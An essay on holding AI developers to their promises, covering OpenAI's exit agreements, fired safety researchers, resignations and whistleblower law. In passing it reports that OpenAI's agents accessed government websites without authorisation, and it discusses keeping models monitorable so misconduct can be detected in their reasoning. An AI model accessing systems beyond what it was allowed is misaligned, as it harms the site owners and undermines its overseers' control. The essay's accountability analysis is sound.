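A bad answer is also informative. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October letter to Sam Altman from 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned OpenAI's executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that its newest models were poorly monitored during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Someone who gets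 such an answer knows the company has made a choice, and gains little by asking again.

If the explanation doesn't solve the problem, the evaluator can invoke the contract by sending a formal notice that names the broken clause and sets a deadline for fixing the breach. If the developer misses the deadline, the evaluator can go to arbitration or court. The evaluator pays legal fees and loses some goodwill, but can win access or money. The claim fails if the evaluator files it after the legal time limit, as Musk did in his suit against OpenAI.

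An evaluator can withhold the next stage of its work to put pressure on the developer without waiting for a court ruling. This also delays the evaluator's own research, and may break the contract unless a clause allows it. The evaluator can no longer do this once it has delivered the last stage.

A board or regulator can overrule the managers who broke the promise. Complaining to one will probably damage relations with those managers, and the board may side with them. The complaint has to arrive before the company does something irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights.

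An evaluator that speaks publicly warns others who might rely on the developer, and can bring pressure from customers and legislators. But it may lose future access or face a lawsuit, and it can't fully take back an accusation that proves wrong. It should therefore publish the promise and the dates and let readers compare them. It may be unable to do this if it has signed away the right to speak.

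An employee who leaves deprives the company of their work and good name, but gives up pay, unvested shares, access to evidence and most influence over colleagues. Leaving has little effect if the company has already found a replacement.

Anyone who believes lives are at risk should skip most of these steps and go to a regulator at once, without first alerting a company that might destroy evidence. In an ordinary dispute, the injured party should decide at the start how long it will give each step. Otherwise it can easily spend a year waiting for explanations.

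### Why a threat to leave strengthens a complaint

The economist Albert Hirschman studied these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, so they complain first. Complaints work better when the organisation believes that people will leave if it ignores them.

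Suppose a company would have to spend 40 to fix a problem and would lose 100 if the researcher who complained about it left. If the company cares only about these costs, it compares the researcher's chance of leaving if it fixes the problem with the chance if it doesn't.

| Researcher | Chance of leaving if ignored | Chance of leaving if the company fixes the problem | Expected loss avoided by fixing it |
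|---|---|---|---|
| Would never leave | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Will probably leave unless the company acts | 70% | 10% | 60 |
| Has almost decided to leave anyway | 90% | 80% | 10 |

The company acts only for the researcher in the middle row, whose decision to stay depends on its response. It can safely ignore complaints from researchers who will stay or leave whatever it does. A researcher who threatens to resign should therefore say what would persuade them to stay. Savings or another job offer make the threat more believable, while a large block of shares that vests next year makes it less so.

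Acting in large numbers also helps. More than 700 OpenAI employees got Altman reinstated within days in 2023 by threatening to follow him to Microsoft, whereas a few resignations would probably have achieved nothing.

Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and those who remain complain less. If an AI company's most worried researchers resign one at a time, its managers may face less opposition after each departure. But staying can weaken voice too. Hirschman thought that US officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the government lost influence partly because their colleagues knew they wouldn't resign.

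Leaving an organisation also helps less when its actions affect everybody. Unlike a customer who escapes a bank's bad service by changing banks, a researcher who leaves an AI company because it might cause a catastrophe is still exposed to that catastrophe. The researcher therefore has a strong reason to keep speaking out after leaving, and an agreement that forbids this removes the main thing they could still do.

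### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or tell anyone that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI that they had already earned. Vox found that OpenAI had given some departing employees only seven days to sign.

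This was a hold-up, because employees had worked for years partly in return for equity and learned of the extra condition when they could no longer take back their work. OpenAI's corporate documents gave it broad power over the equity, but an employee would have had to read them very closely to foresee how the company might use that power.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Because he hadn't signed, he was free to tell people what the company had asked of him.

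The day after Vox's first article, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. The signature shows that he had the chance to know about the provision, but it doesn't prove that he lied, because a chief executive may sign papers without studying every clause.

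Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from promises not to criticise it, unless the promise was mutual. Altman later said the change should let employees "raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. In July, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement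 terms.

Public exposure worked unusually quickly in this case. The documents were clear, so OpenAI couldn't plausibly dispute what they allowed. It also lost little by giving up the power, since by its own account it had never used it. Public criticism did much less for the Superalignment team, because keeping OpenAI's promise to the team would have taken scarce chips away from other projects. A job applicant can avoid the problem by asking to see the exit papers before accepting an offer, when they would lose only the job by refusing to sign.

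### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was trying to get rival companies to keep their models monitorable, so that people could detect misconduct by reading a model's reasoning. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

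A week later the three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They denied leaking information to the press about a new model design that would be harder to monitor, and said the article had undermined their work. They believed all their outside contacts had been part of their jobs.

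They gave a separate explanation for each person. Korbak had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation. Balesni had worked with the knowledge of board members and senior executives, consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had received access to an executive's email for recruiting, and IT hadn't removed it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

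The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. The three feared that remaining employees no longer knew what conduct could get them fired.

OpenAI replied the next day that a "thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't publish specific reasons (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

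Forlini adds that Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. Balesni thought OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Constantin writes that, according to reports later in October, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones during its investigation and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The three researchers maintain that they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

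This detail supports OpenAI's case more than its public statements do. The company had negotiated the right to redact non-public information from the investigators' report. If an employee sent such information to an investigator in messages that then vanished, OpenAI could not tell what it needed to protect. But many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, and using them doesn't show what the messages contained. Losing the messages also hurt the researchers, because a full record might have cleared them.

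In their letter of October 29, the House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked Altman what they had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. The Democrats wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by November 13. No reply from OpenAI had become public by early December.

OpenAI hasn't identified the policies it says the researchers broke, or shown that those policies were in force at the time. Nobody outside the company knows whether the messages contained confidential information. It is also unknown who was behind the leak, or whether the researchers' views on safety influenced the decision. OpenAI could have issued the same statements whether it was enforcing its rules or punishing critics, so they do little to show which it was doing.

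OpenAI may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees. The three who were dismissed could remove one legal obstacle by agreeing in writing to let OpenAI disclose why it dismissed them. OpenAI could also publish the relevant policies, with their dates, without discussing the individuals.

One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI included METR in its pilots for embedded evaluators.

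### Rules that would have settled the dispute

Most of the disagreement is about what the researchers were allowed to do. OpenAI could have settled this in advance with a few written rules.

| Disputed conduct | Rule that would have settled it |
|---|---|
| Korbak's conversations with METR | A list of staff who may speak to the evaluator and of the subjects they may discuss |
| Disappearing messages | One approved channel, with a complete archive |
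| Balesni's work with other companies | Written authority from a named executive, who clears each document before he shares it |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | Access that ends automatically, and no penalty for promptly reporting an accidental opening |
| The dismissals themselves | Written reasons, time to respond and a review by someone outside management |

For contact with evaluators, the company and the evaluator could agree on this wording, which the company would also add to its staff rules:

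> **Staff contact.** Listed employees may use the approved channel to share non-public information on the listed subjects with the evaluator. A named officer will answer, within one working day, any question about what they may share. The company will not discipline anyone who follows that answer or the rules in force at the time.

If the company could read the archive whenever it liked, employees might be afraid to report anything awkward. A neutral third party could hold the archive and open only the relevant messages when a dispute arises. Employees with a complaint about the company would still need a private way to reach the evaluator.

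These rules would have protected OpenAI as well. If Korbak had ignored a list he had signed, the company could have pointed to the list and ended most of the argument in a day. Rules make a false reason for removing a critic easier to expose, though they can't prevent a company from inventing one.

### Three resignations compared

Jan Leike, Jacob Coxon and David Robinson all left voluntarily and publicly criticised their employers. Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had first-hand knowledge of a specific broken promise. OpenAI also lost him to a competitor, Anthropic, which he joined within weeks.

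Before the end of May, OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee, which later gained the power to halt releases. Vox had revealed the exit agreements in the same week that Leike spoke out, so nobody can say how much his departure contributed to the board's decision. He didn't get the chips his team wanted. The Decoder reports that Altman later reaffirmed a pledge to devote at least 20% of OpenAI's computing power to safety measures. That wording is broader than the original promise to the Superalignment team, because it could include routine testing of new products.

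Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of caring more about beating each other than about safety. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension." Evan Hubinger, its alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

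Politicians responded quickly to Jacob Coxon's letter. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits it with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the city council speaker invited him to testify on October 5, while the council considered a package of AI safeguards.

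It is harder to show that Coxon changed what the companies did. Amodei published his call for a slower pace four days after the posts, but gave other reasons for it. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25, and said three days later that, because of safety concerns, it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. By then OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, which probably gave it a more urgent reason to pause. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. He almost certainly helped to put the subject on the political agenda, but Congress had passed no binding law on it by the end of the month.

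Robinson left OpenAI in October after leading the safety reports for 12 launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as arguing that OpenAI's method of releasing systems and then improving their safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. The News International reports that he wanted the rigour of a nuclear plant.

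No specific change at OpenAI is known to have followed Robinson's resignation. The company had already paused its most advanced training, so it could say it was already doing part of what he asked. A culture is also harder to repair on demand than a contract clause. His essay may still influence legislators or future employees, but after two months it is too early to tell.

The departures suggest that a resignation achieves most when the person names a promise or practice that outsiders can check and says what would fix it. It also helps if colleagues who stay confirm the account, since they still have the access that the person leaving has lost. Attention alone is less reliable. Coxon reached far more people than Kokotajlo had in 2024, but Kokotajlo's complaint concerned a document that OpenAI could simply cancel, so the company withdrew its exit agreements within a week.

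### What the law protects

American law often leaves AI employees unprotected when they warn about danger. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the law generally protects private-sector workers only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing. If an employee had warned a government agency before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI's tests were dangerous, they might not have been protected, because dangerous testing isn't necessarily illegal.

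California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

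The Act sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the most serious safety incidents. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he might not have qualified even if he had reported his concerns to the attorney general. SB 53 doesn't cover statements to journalists or outside evaluators either, so it probably wouldn't have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, even if they had been warnings and not, as he says, part of his job.

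At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force whistleblower disputes into private arbitration.

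In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Their amendment also covers contractors, so it could help an evaluator working under contract to a developer. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower provisions. None of these proposals had become law by late August, and there is no record of a later vote enacting any of them.

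Sayidali and colleagues think the proposals get most things right but don't yet address every pressure that keeps insiders quiet. Retaliation, for example, is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither can a colleague deciding whether to raise a similar objection.

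Even a good whistleblower law mostly helps after the damage is done. A dismissed researcher may receive back pay years later, when the model they warned about is long out of date. Employees should therefore talk to a lawyer before making a report, because whether the law protects them can depend on whom they tell. SB 53, for example, protects a letter to the attorney general but not a post on social media, even though the post reaches more people.

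### Repairing trust after a breach

The two sides may want to work together again even after a serious breach. Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow tested how far trust recovers in *Promises and Lies* (2006). In each round of a game, participants could keep some money or pass it to a partner. Any money they passed was tripled, and the partner then chose how much to return. The researchers had the partner behave badly at first and then fairly. Before behaving badly, the partner also made some participants a false promise.

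Participants whose partner had treated them badly but not deceived them came to trust the partner again after a consistent run of fair treatment. If the partner had also deceived them, their trust never fully recovered, even with an apology, a new promise and the same run of fair treatment. A promise to behave better sped up recovery, but it helped less if the partner had deceived them.

A laboratory game lasts less than an hour, so "never" only means not within that time. An organisation can also replace the people who lied, which the partner in the game could not do. Still, the result is a strong reason for a company that can't keep a promise to say so early. OpenAI instead let its promise to the Superalignment team stand while refusing requests for chips, which gave the team reason to suspect deception as well as a broken promise.

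Peter Kim and colleagues found in 2004 that an apology restored more trust than a denial when people thought the accused had been incompetent, but a denial did better when they thought the accused had been dishonest. Companies therefore have a reason to describe a breach as an oversight even if it was deliberate. The injured party should give that explanation little weight unless the company provides records that support it.

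If those records show an honest failure, the evaluator can start again with a small stage of work and let the developer earn back larger stages. If they show that the developer lied, the evaluator may still find the developer worth dealing with. In that case, the evaluator should ask for payment in advance, access before it hands over any tests, and the right to publish every refusal, so that it loses little if the developer lies again.
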